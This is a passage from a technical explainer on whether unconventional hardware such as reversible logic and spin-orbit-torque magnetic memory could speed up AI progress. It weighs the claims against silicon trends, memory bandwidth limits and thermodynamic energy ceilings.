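# Could unconventional hardware such as spintronic or quantum devices change the pace of AI progress?

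## How hardware affects the pace of AI progress

Unconventional computing hardware stores or processes information by means other than the digital silicon circuits of ordinary computers. Examples include memory that stores each bit as the direction of a magnet, chips that calculate inside their own memory, circuits that flip at random between 0 and 1, processors that multiply with light, and quantum computers. Developers of such devices often report tenfold or greater gains in speed or energy efficiency on an operation that AI relies on. How much such a gain would speed up AI depends on how much of AI's cost the operation accounts for, and on how fast ordinary chips improve while the new device is still in the laboratory.

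### What a chip does in training and inference

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training fits the weights to data, and inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. To get from one layer of the model to the next, a chip multiplies the numbers in the list by weights and adds up the products. This operation, called matrix multiplication, makes up most of the arithmetic in both training and inference. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Applying a weight to one token therefore takes two FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. FLOP/s is the number of operations a chip performs per second, and FLOP/J is the number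 it performs per joule of energy.

Almost all of this arithmetic runs on CMOS chips. CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) technology builds digital logic from pairs of silicon transistors that act as switches. Inside an AI chip, the arithmetic units sit next to a small amount of very fast memory called SRAM. SRAM takes up too much area to hold a large model, so the weights are usually stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The chip has to move the weights from HBM to the arithmetic units whenever a calculation needs them.

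Google's TPU and Nvidia's GPUs differ considerably in design, but both are conventional because they do exact digital arithmetic in CMOS and keep the weights in separate memory. An unconventional device may instead rely on a different physical effect, such as magnetism or quantum superposition, or use ordinary transistors in an unusual way, for example to do arithmetic inside the memory or to produce random bits.

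In a training run, the model predicts the tokens of a huge body of text, an algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the errors, and the chips adjust every weight slightly. The chips process so many tokens in each step that they use each weight they fetch in thousands of multiplications, so arithmetic is usually most of the work. The chips also have to communicate, because a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is far too big for one chip. Developers spread the run over a cluster whose chips exchange partial results and weight updates at every step. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading cluster of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. Chips fall short of their theoretical peak because of waiting and overhead, and Pilz and colleagues assume that they reach 40% of it when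 estimating the hardware behind a training run.

Inference has two phases. During prefill, the chips can process all the tokens in the user's prompt together, much as in training. During decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and the chips must read the weights from memory again for each new token.

### How much of the growth comes from better chips

Developers have improved AI largely by using more computation, and the research group Epoch AI tracks where that computation comes from. Most of the figures in the table below are from its *Trends in AI*, as of November 2026, and the energy figure is from its *What you need to know about AI chips*. Performance per dollar, or price-performance, is the computation per second that one dollar of hardware buys. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

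| Quantity | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation in training frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× | 0.70 | 5 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 0.54 | 7 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold (since 2024) | 2.5× | 0.40 | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× | 0.17 | 1.7 years |
| Chip energy efficiency | about 1.4× | 0.15 | about 2 years |

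If yearly spending rises 3.5-fold and hardware provides 1.49 times as much computation per dollar, the amount of computation bought rises 5.2-fold. This is close to the fivefold yearly growth in training computation, although the figures cover different years and the match is partly luck. Measured in orders of magnitude, better value per dollar accounts for about a quarter of the yearly growth, and higher spending accounts for nearly all the rest.

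Pilz and colleagues find a similar split in data on about 500 AI supercomputers. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips and the performance per chip each grew 1.6-fold a year, so better chips account for half of that growth. But the better chips also cost more. The hardware cost of the leading machines rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar rose only about 1.3-fold. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year, which adds computation without new hardware. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

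The pattern is similar for electricity. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centers in 2024 and again in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. More efficient hardware therefore contributed a factor of about 1.3 a year, and expansion a factor of three. The table's figure of 40% a year may be slightly too high for energy efficiency. Pilz and colleagues find 34% for whole data centers. Between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, Nvidia roughly tripled the computation its chips do per watt, which works out to 32% a year.

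Anthropic spent $433 million on computation in 2023 and was spending close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. No company can keep multiplying its budget like this for long. The 49% may not last either, since silicon transistors have physical limits. If spending growth slowed before hardware progress did, better hardware would account for a larger share of the remaining growth in computation, and an unconventional device with a real cost advantage would matter more than it does in 2026.

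The 49% is an average, for which Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 36 to 66%, and the gains were uneven. Price-performance hardly moved from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over most of the spending. The figure uses each chip's specified peak performance, which real workloads do not reach. It also depends on pricing as well as physics. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second (operations multiplied by the number of bits in each number), while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 trillion. The comparison favors Google because its chips are counted at the price it pays its manufacturing partners. But part of the gap is Nvidia's profit margin, so a new device that is cheap to make could still sell at a high price.

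### The memory wall

FLOP/s per dollar leaves out how quickly memory can supply a chip with data, which matters a great deal for inference. This speed has grown more slowly than chips' calculation speed, and engineers call the resulting gap the memory wall.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of running Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At four bits per weight, the model fills 500 gigabytes. The rack's HBM can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 0.87 milliseconds. If a single user sends a prompt of 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 tokens back, the arithmetic for the prompt takes about one millisecond. Generating the answer takes about 868 milliseconds because the rack reads all the weights once for each token, and the arithmetic units are busy for less than one millisecond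 of that time.

In practice, providers serve many users in a batch, so each reading of the weights yields the next token of every user's answer. With 100 users, decoding takes 918 milliseconds, compared with 868 for one user, and produces 100 times as many tokens. The extra 50 milliseconds come from the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for each conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text. Users cannot share this cache the way they share the weights.

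Providers can also use idle arithmetic units to process new prompts while generating other answers. Arithmetic and memory traffic then balance at about 870 users per rack, and above that arithmetic is the limit. For prompts of 25,000 tokens, the balance falls to 130 users, because the arithmetic that relates each token to all the earlier ones grows faster than the memory traffic. So memory bandwidth often limits text generation, but not always, depending on prompt length and batch size.

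These numbers assume ideal hardware. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real benchmark runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed but only 30% of their peak memory bandwidth. The second figure also reflects the time chips spend passing data to one another, which this model, unlike some others, does not treat separately. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, includes network bandwidth and delay when he calculates how much a provider must pay for faster answers. *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025) describes any chip by its computing speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and synchronization delay.

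Memory has also been the hardest component for manufacturers to supply. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies HBM as the bottleneck in AI chip production from 2025, after an earlier shortage of packaging capacity had eased. In May 2026 all three suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Some customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. The four leading US chip designers increased their total spending on components from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the component cost of an AI chip by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The logic dies, which do the arithmetic, made up 13%.

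Measuring a chip's inference performance requires more than counting FLOP/s. For Epoch AI, Li (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit FLOP/s of the older H100, but about 25 times the capacity for agentic work, in which a model carries out a long task in many steps and must keep a long history available. It also isolates the effect of the links between chips, reporting that the same generation of silicon delivers about 1.9 times as much per chip when Nvidia connects it in groups of 72 instead of eight.

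In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then combined the index with sales data and found that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold over one year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI estimates that the total HBM bandwidth of the AI chips shipped has been growing at a similar rate to inference capacity, 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, which suggests that memory explains much of the difference between inference and computing growth. Epoch AI's May 2026 projection was lower, at 3.4-fold a year. It assumed 72-chip racks throughout, so it may have missed the gain from moving to larger groups of chips.

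None of this required new physics. Conventional engineering of memory and wiring added a factor of almost 1.8 in a single year on top of the growth in FLOP/s. Output can sometimes rise even without new chips. The storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran eight Nvidia chips on recorded coding sessions, with and without a shared layer of flash storage for old context, and Nexithon Technologies reports 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour with the storage. WEKA sells such storage, so the test probably shows it at its best, but the gain has a plausible cause. Without the storage, 60% of the prompt-reading work went into text that the cluster had already processed. Any claim that a new device beats "a GPU" at AI needs to be judged against these continuing improvements, since a device that beat the H100 tenfold at agentic inference would still fall short of the GB300.

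### When a device improves only part of the cost

Computer designers have a standard formula for improvements that touch only part of a job, Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Set the original cost of the job at 1. A new device improves a share f of that cost by a factor s, and the rest stays as it was. The new cost is then (1 − f) + f/s, and the overall improvement is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

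If a device makes the work behind 60% of a job's cost ten times cheaper, then f = 0.6 and s = 10. The rest of the job still costs 0.4 of the original total and the improved part now costs 0.06, for a new total of 0.46. The whole job becomes 2.2 times cheaper, which equals about six months of growth in training computation at the current rate. Improving the device further would help little, because even if it did its share for free, the remaining 0.4 would limit the improvement to 2.5 times.

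| Share of the cost improved (f) | s = 10 | s = 100 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.13× | 1.15× | 1.15× |
| 0.6 | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 0.9 | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 0.99 | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

The row for 0.13 corresponds to the logic dies. If all of an AI chip's arithmetic were free but the chip still needed the same memory and packaging, its components would cost about 13% less. The row for 0.6 is close to HBM's share of component cost.

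Even that row overstates the benefit of cheaper memory, because components are only part of a chip's price. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $196 billion of AI chips bought in 2025, while the four US designers spent $52 billion on components. The two totals do not cover exactly the same chips, but HBM seems to make up roughly a sixth of what buyers pay. If memory became ten times cheaper and the designers kept their margins, a dollar would buy about 1.2 times as many chips. The benefit could well be larger during a shortage, since a substitute for HBM would also let manufacturers build more chips.

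The share f can refer to money, time or energy, and the three can differ widely for the same device. Speculative decoding, a common software technique, illustrates Amdahl's law for time. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass, so the hardware reads the weights fewer times. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed for a given batch. It does not speed up prefill, so the overall speedup is only 1.6 to 2-fold. Amdahl's law predicts that range if decoding took between 56% and 75% of the time.

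On a well-run inference rack, arithmetic and memory traffic overlap, so the slower of the two determines the total time. Amdahl's law assumes instead that the parts of a job run one after another, so that speeding up any part saves some time. In Epoch AI's example with 100 users, a full cycle of prompts and answers needs about 150 milliseconds of arithmetic and 919 milliseconds of memory traffic, so it takes 919 milliseconds. An arithmetic unit ten times faster would not shorten the cycle. Memory ten times faster would cut it to 150 milliseconds, a 6.1-fold speedup, because arithmetic would then be the limit. With 870 users, arithmetic and memory traffic take about 1.3 seconds each, so making only one of them ten times faster would save no time.

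## How much better ordinary silicon can still become

A device that takes ten years to reach data centers will have to compete with the chips on sale by then. If energy efficiency keeps growing by about 40% a year, those chips will do 29 times as much computation per joule as today's. How long silicon can keep improving at this rate depends on how far it is from physical limits. Researchers usually measure that distance in energy, because physics sets a minimum energy for some operations but no minimum price for a chip.

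### Where a chip loses energy

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate how many FLOP/J a CMOS chip could reach if its designers cared about energy above everything else. They assume 4-bit numbers, the smallest format in common use for AI, and split the energy of one operation into two parts:

E = E_transistor + E_interconnect.

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors. A transistor stores a little energy when it switches, and ordinary logic turns that energy into heat every time. E_transistor is the heat per switch multiplied by the number of switches per operation. Ho and colleagues take the heat per switch from earlier studies, which put it at 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They estimate the number of switches starting from a 4-bit multiplier circuit, which needs about 300 transistors. Typically only a tenth of a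 chip's transistors switch in any cycle, which gives a minimum of 30 switches. Real chips also need control circuits. Even if only a third of the H100's 80 billion transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as the multipliers alone would need. Ho and colleagues set the upper bound at 3,000 switches.

The second part is the cost of the wires between transistors, which the chip must charge and discharge to send a signal:

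E_interconnect = C × L × N × V².

C is the capacitance per meter of wire (the charge each meter holds per volt), L is the average length of a wire, N is the number of wires charged per operation, and V is the supply voltage. N has the same range as the number of switches, 30 to 3,000. The table compares present values of the other three with the ranges that Ho and colleagues consider possible. The last column shows the saving if each quantity reached the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale.

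| Quantity | Present chips | Possible range | Saving at mid-range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance of wire (picofarads per meter) | 200 | 20 to 200 | 3.2× |
| Average wire length (nanometers) | about 240 | 12.5 to 190 | 4.9× |
| Supply voltage (volts) | about 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 8.2× |

Together these savings would cut the energy lost in wires about 130-fold, with voltage contributing the most because it enters as a square.

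Transistors also leak a little current when they are switched off. Eighty billion transistors of an older type would waste about 520 watts this way, about three quarters of the H100's 700-watt power budget. In the early 2000s the industry predicted in its roadmap that leakage would soon account for most of a chip's power use. Manufacturers then adopted the FinFET, a transistor with a different shape. By the same calculation, 80 billion FinFETs would waste only about 0.01 watts, so Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of their final model.

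They then repeatedly draw random values from all the ranges and add the two energies. At mid-range values, the switching energy alone would allow about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J, as would the wire energy alone. The combined result is lower, with a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, because the energies add up and the larger one dominates in most draws.

The H100 reaches 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers. The size of a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits, so Ho and colleagues count one 16-bit operation as sixteen 4-bit operations. This puts the ceiling at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit FLOP/J, 207 times the H100's efficiency. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction, which matches the range of 50 to 1,000 times in their summary.

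### The Landauer limit

A more basic limit applies to any machine that erases information, whatever its material. Consider a memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 regardless of what it held. The cell had two possible states before and has one afterwards. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant k times the natural logarithm of the number of equally likely states, so the cell's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, that takes heat of at least

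E = kT ln 2.

At about room temperature (T = 300 K), with k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, the limit of kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2, but the difference is tiny compared with their other uncertainties. Physicists confirmed the principle on a one-bit memory in 2012, as Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013) note in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*.

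Cooling a chip lowers the limit, but it doesn't lower the minimum total energy once refrigeration is included. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the limit at −269°C. At that temperature, about 4 K, the limit is 75 times lower than at 300 K. But even an ideal refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move each joule of heat from the chip into a warm room. Adding the original joule brings the total to 75, which exactly cancels the gain. Real refrigerators need more work, so cooling takes away much of the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over current chips.

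In a self-described rough note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), the research organization Forethought converts the limit into FLOP/J. An operation on two 8-bit numbers outputs one, so it loses at least 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. Dividing 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule by 10 gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/J, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above Forethought's figure of 10¹³ for current chips.

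Forethought's assumption of ten erasures is close to the theoretical minimum for an 8-bit multiplication, but ordinary circuits erase far more. Hänninen and colleagues counted about 140 gates in a standard 4-bit multiplier that each lose up to two bits, or about 280 erasures per multiplication. The theoretical minimum for the same task is 5. At 8 bits, the minimum would double to about 10, because it grows in proportion to the number of bits, while erasures in the standard circuit grow with the square of that number, to about 1,100. With that circuit, the Landauer ceiling drops to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/J, about 4.5 orders of magnitude above Forethought's baseline. Hänninen and colleagues saw considerable room for circuits that lose less information, but knew of no published designs.

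A working chip also can't store bits at the bare Landauer energy, because thermal noise would keep flipping them. Ho and colleagues allow 10 to 100 times more energy for reliability, which lowers the ceiling to between 3 × 10¹⁵ and 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/J at 8 bits. Their own model, which includes wires, gives about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J. The two estimates differ mainly in how ideal a circuit they assume. Forethought's 6.5 orders of magnitude would require multipliers that nobody has designed, operating with almost no margin against noise.

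### How firm the 200-fold estimate is

The result depends on how one converts between number formats. The square rule describes a multiplier circuit, but for whole chips, Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that halving the precision roughly doubles the throughput. The amount of data that wires and memory carry is proportional to the number of bits, which probably explains much of the difference. By Epoch AI's rule, a chip like the H100 would do 5.6 × 10¹² 4-bit FLOP/J, and the ceiling would be about 840 times higher instead of 207 times.

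Forethought's comparison has a similar problem, because Forethought does not say which precision its 10¹³ FLOP/J refers to. By the rule of thumb, the H100 gets about 2.8 × 10¹² FLOP/J at 8 bits, which would put the Landauer ceiling 7 orders of magnitude away. Chips also gained in the past from smaller number formats, as AI moved from 32 bits to 8 or 4, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further. The 4-bit ceiling leaves no room for further gains from smaller formats.

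Some of the physical assumptions look optimistic. The capacitance of wires stayed at about 200 picofarads per meter from 2007 to 2022, and the industry roadmap projects no improvement for another 15 years. It also projects that the spacing of transistor gates will shrink only from 48 to 38 nanometers by 2037, and it projects a supply voltage of 0.6 volts. If wire length follows gate spacing, wire energy would fall by a factor of only 1.7, unless designers also find ways to charge fewer wires per operation.

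Lowering the voltage would help most, but below a certain point transistors leak more and switch more slowly. One group of studies that Ho and colleagues cite finds the best balance near 0.2 volts, while another source puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, which would only halve the energy. Ho and colleagues say that low-voltage operation, leakage at low voltage and the correlations between the variables are among the parts of their model that most need work.

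The model also leaves out most of the energy used by memory, because its shortest wires are those inside an arithmetic unit. At the ceiling, a 4-bit operation would use about 0.2 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). Reading one bit from DRAM, the type of memory in an HBM stack, takes about 5,000 femtojoules in current systems, so reading a 4-bit weight takes about 20,000. If memory did not improve, a chip would have to apply each weight to nearly 50,000 tokens before arithmetic used as much energy as fetching the weight. For a chip generating text for 300 users at once, the last factor of 100 in arithmetic efficiency would cut the combined energy of arithmetic and fetching weights by only about 40%.

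Ho and colleagues' definition of CMOS excludes analog circuits, bits stored as electron spin, optical links and arithmetic done inside memory. Their ceiling therefore applies only to conventional chips, and many unconventional devices could exceed it without breaking any law of physics.

### When silicon would reach the ceiling

Epoch AI's overview of AI chips says that leading chips become about 40% more efficient each year, but also that their efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which would mean growth of only 29% a year. The original analysis, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), gives a doubling time of two years, close to the 2.1 years that 40% annual growth implies. Ho and colleagues cite 2.7 years for GPUs working with 32-bit numbers, so the overview may have combined two different series.

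The table counts from the H100's release in 2022.

| Improvement over the H100 | At 40% a year | Doubling every 2.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50× | 12 years (2034) | 15 years (2037) |
| 200× | 16 years (2038) | 21 years (2043) |
| 1,000× | 21 years (2043) | 27 years (2049) |

A new device that takes ten years to arrive would have to compete with silicon that is 29 times better than today's at the faster rate, or 13 times better at the slower rate. The rates of 32% and 34% from the previous section fall between these two. Some of the possible improvement has already happened. According to the 2024 analysis, Meta's MTIA chip achieves up to 2.1 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOP/J, and the central estimate is about 140 times higher.

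Progress will probably slow before it reaches the ceiling, unless AI speeds up chip research enough to compensate. *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency*, an article in the US national laboratory's Sandia News, argues that efficiency gains will soon slow because engineers have already made the easy ones. A manufacturing technology that IBM presented in June 2026, and describes as the first below 1 nanometer, fits that view. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that the technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than IBM's 2-nanometer chip from 2021 and could reach the market within five years. A gain of 70% in five years is 11% a year. If that is typical of advances in transistors, chip designers have to find most of the 40% elsewhere, for example in simpler control circuits.

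The ceiling on energy efficiency would take a while to limit the price of computation. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 in 2023 and the electricity to run it for five years at about $3,000. If chips became free and reached the efficiency ceiling, the same money would buy about 2,300 times as much computation. Performance per dollar has recently grown 49% a year, and at that rate a gain of this size would take 19 years. Total energy supply is an even more distant limit. At the efficiency ceiling, the energy the world consumed in 2021 would power about 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4.

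### Reversible computing

The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. An ordinary AND gate does so because three of its four possible inputs give the output 0, so the input can't always be recovered from the output. A reversible gate's outputs contain enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. A computer built from such gates can calculate a result, copy it, and then run the calculation backwards to clear its intermediate values without erasing them. Physics sets no minimum energy for the reversible steps.

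In practice, the main attraction is a much larger saving. An ordinary circuit loses ½CV² each time it charges a capacitance C through a transistor, because the full voltage appears suddenly and drives a rush of current. Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually and later draw the charge back into the power supply. With a resistance R and a ramp lasting a time t, the loss is approximately

E = RC²V²/t.

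In an adiabatic circuit, doubling the ramp time halves the loss. Adiabatic design needs reversible design because the circuit can return charge to the supply only along a conducting path. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a design tool for such circuits, explains that this path exists only if the circuit un-computes its state. Discarding a bit therefore wastes the full switching energy, which is far more than kT ln 2.

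The savings require more time and circuitry. Hänninen and colleagues simulated their 4-bit multiplier in reversible and conventional modes, using an old 2-micrometer process. Reversible operation used nearly 100 times less power at up to 1 MHz, but this advantage had mostly disappeared by 20 or 30 MHz. They expected a 20-nanometer version to keep an advantage up to several GHz. The multiplier also needs 11 steps to compute a result and 11 more to un-compute it, and it can't start another multiplication until it finishes. A conventional pipeline could deliver a result at every step, so matching its output at the same step time would take 22 reversible multipliers.

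The London startup Vaire Computing has built the most advanced hardware of this kind. Its first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit that passes energy back and forth like a pendulum. Before the chip arrived, Vaire predicted from simulations that it would recycle 50% of its energy, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which retells a report from EE Times, gives measurements at a data rate of 500 MHz. The chip's array of capacitors lost 44% less energy than a conventional circuit would have (a factor of 1.77), and its adder lost 29% less (a factor of 1.41). Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation.

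The result shows that an on-chip supply can recover more energy than it wastes. For AI, though, a factor of 1.41 equals only about one year of ordinary progress. Vaire also measured it on simple logic in a 22-nanometer process, which is several generations old.

Vaire is aiming for a 4,000-fold improvement over 10 to 15 years, co-founder Hannah Earley says in Boing Boing's *breakthrough in reversible computing technology* (2025). A planned resonator with a tiny moving part should recover 99.97% of the energy, which would cut losses by a factor of about 3,300 if nothing else in the chip wasted any. At 40% a year, ordinary silicon would improve 29- to 156-fold over the same period. If Vaire succeeds, reversible chips would therefore still be far more energy-efficient. Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples.

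The price of hardware is a bigger obstacle for AI. Adiabatic circuits trade speed for energy roughly one for one, according to *RENESIS*. Suppose an H100 could run at a tenth of its speed with a tenth of the energy per operation. A buyer would need ten of them for the same output, and would spend an extra $270,000 on chips to save $2,700 on electricity. The trade makes sense only if the chips are very cheap or the buyer can't get more power. Reversible chips run cooler, so engineers could pack them closer together, but doing so also raises the cost, according to Science News.

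*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026) counts about a dozen research programs that have made adiabatic test chips, none of which became a commercial product. DeBenedictis blames losses in the inductors, the coils that store energy between steps. A reversible version of a one-kilowatt chip still has about a kilowatt flowing in and out of its logic, and the power supply has to recover and return nearly all of that energy on every cycle. He proposes superconducting inductors, which store more energy in less space but need deep cooling. He calculates that converting an Nvidia B200 to reversible logic would still take hundreds of layers of these inductors. One layer would be enough for the small control chips of quantum computers, which already operate at about 4 K.

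## Magnetic memory on AI chips

Magnetic random-access memory (MRAM) could save energy in storage. It stores each bit as the direction of a tiny magnet, which stays as it is without power. SRAM, which holds each bit in a small loop of transistors, and DRAM, which holds it as charge on a capacitor, both lose their contents when the power goes off. MRAM is already on sale. *Electrical control of magnetism by electric field and current-induced torques* (2023) gives the example of Huawei's GT2 smartwatch, which has a Sony GPS receiver with MRAM made by Samsung. An AI chip would need faster MRAM, and much of the recent research aims to replace the SRAM on processors.

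### How a junction stores and reads a bit

Magnetic memory stores each bit in a magnetic tunnel junction, which has two thin magnetic layers separated by an insulator about one nanometer thick. The magnetization of the reference layer is fixed, while that of the free layer can point in the same direction or the opposite one. These two states represent 0 and 1.

To read the bit, a circuit applies a small voltage and measures the current. Electrons cross the insulator by quantum tunneling. Each electron has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet itself, and it keeps that spin as it crosses. When the layers are parallel, more electrons find a free state with the right spin on the far side, so the resistance is lower. Engineers express the difference as the tunnel magnetoresistance,

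TMR = (R_antiparallel − R_parallel) / R_parallel.

A TMR of 150% means the resistance is 2.5 times as high when the layers' magnetizations are opposed as when they are aligned. That difference is small compared with a transistor's, whose current changes many thousandfold between off and on. If the junctions on a chip vary too much, the read circuit can mistake one state for the other.

An energy barrier E_b separates the two directions of the free layer, and heat occasionally kicks the magnet over it. The average time before this happens is

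τ = τ₀ exp(E_b / kT),

where τ₀ is about one nanosecond. For one bit to last ten years on average, the barrier has to be about 40 kT. For a memory of a billion bits to lose only one bit in ten years, it has to be about 61 kT.

### Writing with a current through the junction or beside it

The older way to write a bit, spin-transfer torque (STT), uses a larger current through the junction. Electrons that pass through the reference layer emerge with their spins mostly aligned with its magnetization. They then transfer some angular momentum to the free layer, which pushes its magnetization toward that of the reference layer. Reversing the current pushes the free layer's magnetization the opposite way, because the reference layer lets aligned electrons through and reflects the others back into the free layer.

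An STT cell is small because one transistor can control both reading and writing. But the torque nearly vanishes when the layers' magnetizations start out exactly parallel or opposed, so each write is delayed until thermal motion tilts the free layer's magnetization slightly. A stronger current shortens the delay but puts more stress on the insulator. *Roadmap of spin-orbit torques* (2021) warns that the currents needed to write within about a nanosecond can damage the insulator, and predicts that STT-MRAM will not be used in any cache faster than the last-level cache, the largest and slowest on a processor.

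With spin-orbit torque (SOT), the write current flows through a strip of heavy metal underneath the free layer instead of through the insulator. In metals such as tungsten, the spin Hall effect deflects electrons with opposite spins toward opposite surfaces of the strip. Electrons with one spin direction gather under the free layer and turn its magnetization. Reversing the current gathers electrons with the opposite spin there, which writes the opposite value.

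The spin Hall angle θ measures how much spin current a metal produces per unit of charge current. *Nitrospinics as a platform from orbital-torque memory to artificial intelligence* (Kumar, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as 0.05 to 0.1 for platinum, 0.1 to 0.2 for tantalum and 0.2 to 0.4 for tungsten. The shape of the device makes up for these low values, because the charge flows through the thin cross-section of the strip while the spins enter through the whole underside of the junction. If the junction has length L and the strip has thickness t, the total spin current can reach θL/t times the charge current. For θ = 0.4, a 75-nanometer junction and a 5-nanometer strip, that is a factor of 6, compared with at most about 1 in an STT cell.

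SOT devices have been fast since at least 2015. *Ultra-fast perpendicular Spin Orbit Torque MRAM* (2015) reports switching with 400-picosecond pulses, at a time when reliable STT writing took at least 4 nanoseconds. The 2021 roadmap cites 300 picoseconds.

The main drawback of SOT cells is their size, because each needs a third terminal and usually a second transistor. *Single-shot dynamics of spin-orbit torque and spin transfer torque switching* (2020) cites an analysis at imec, a Belgian chip research institute, which found standard SOT designs only moderately competitive for this reason. Magnets that point up or down can be very small, but Kumar and colleagues explain that conventional SOT can switch them reliably only with an added magnetic field. Magnets that lie flat don't need the field, but they need an elongated shape that takes up more room.

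SOT cells should also wear out more slowly than STT cells because the write current doesn't pass through the insulator. *Spin-orbit torque switching of magnetic tunnel junctions for memory application* (2022) lists about 10⁹ writes for a dense STT cell, 10¹⁴ for SOT and 10¹⁶ for SRAM. Researchers had predicted unlimited endurance for SOT, but *Unveiling the endurance limit of SOT-MRAM with CoFeB/MgO/CoFeB junctions* (2026), from Beihang University and Truth Memory Corporation, reports that tests on real arrays found a limit, because heat in the write strip wears the device out. With new materials and a new structure, the team put the endurance of a 2-kilobit array at 10¹⁸ writes. They must have extrapolated this figure, since 10¹⁸ writes at one per nanosecond would take 32 years.

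The write endurance that memory on an AI chip needs depends on what it stores. If a provider reloaded a model's weights every minute for ten years, each cell would go through about five million writes, which even STT could withstand. But a cell that stores intermediate results might change every 100 nanoseconds, and it would pass 10¹² writes in 28 hours and 10¹⁴ in four months.

### The arrays built with TSMC

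Commercial CMOS processes already include magnetic tunnel junctions, according to *Technical Review of spin-based computing* (Kurebayashi, Finocchio and colleagues, 2025). The junctions sit among the metal wiring above a chip's transistors. Adding the SOT strip is harder, because manufacturers heat the chip to about 400°C while they build the wiring. Tungsten gives a strong torque only in one crystal form, the β-phase, and heat tends to turn it into the more stable α-phase, which has a smaller spin Hall angle.

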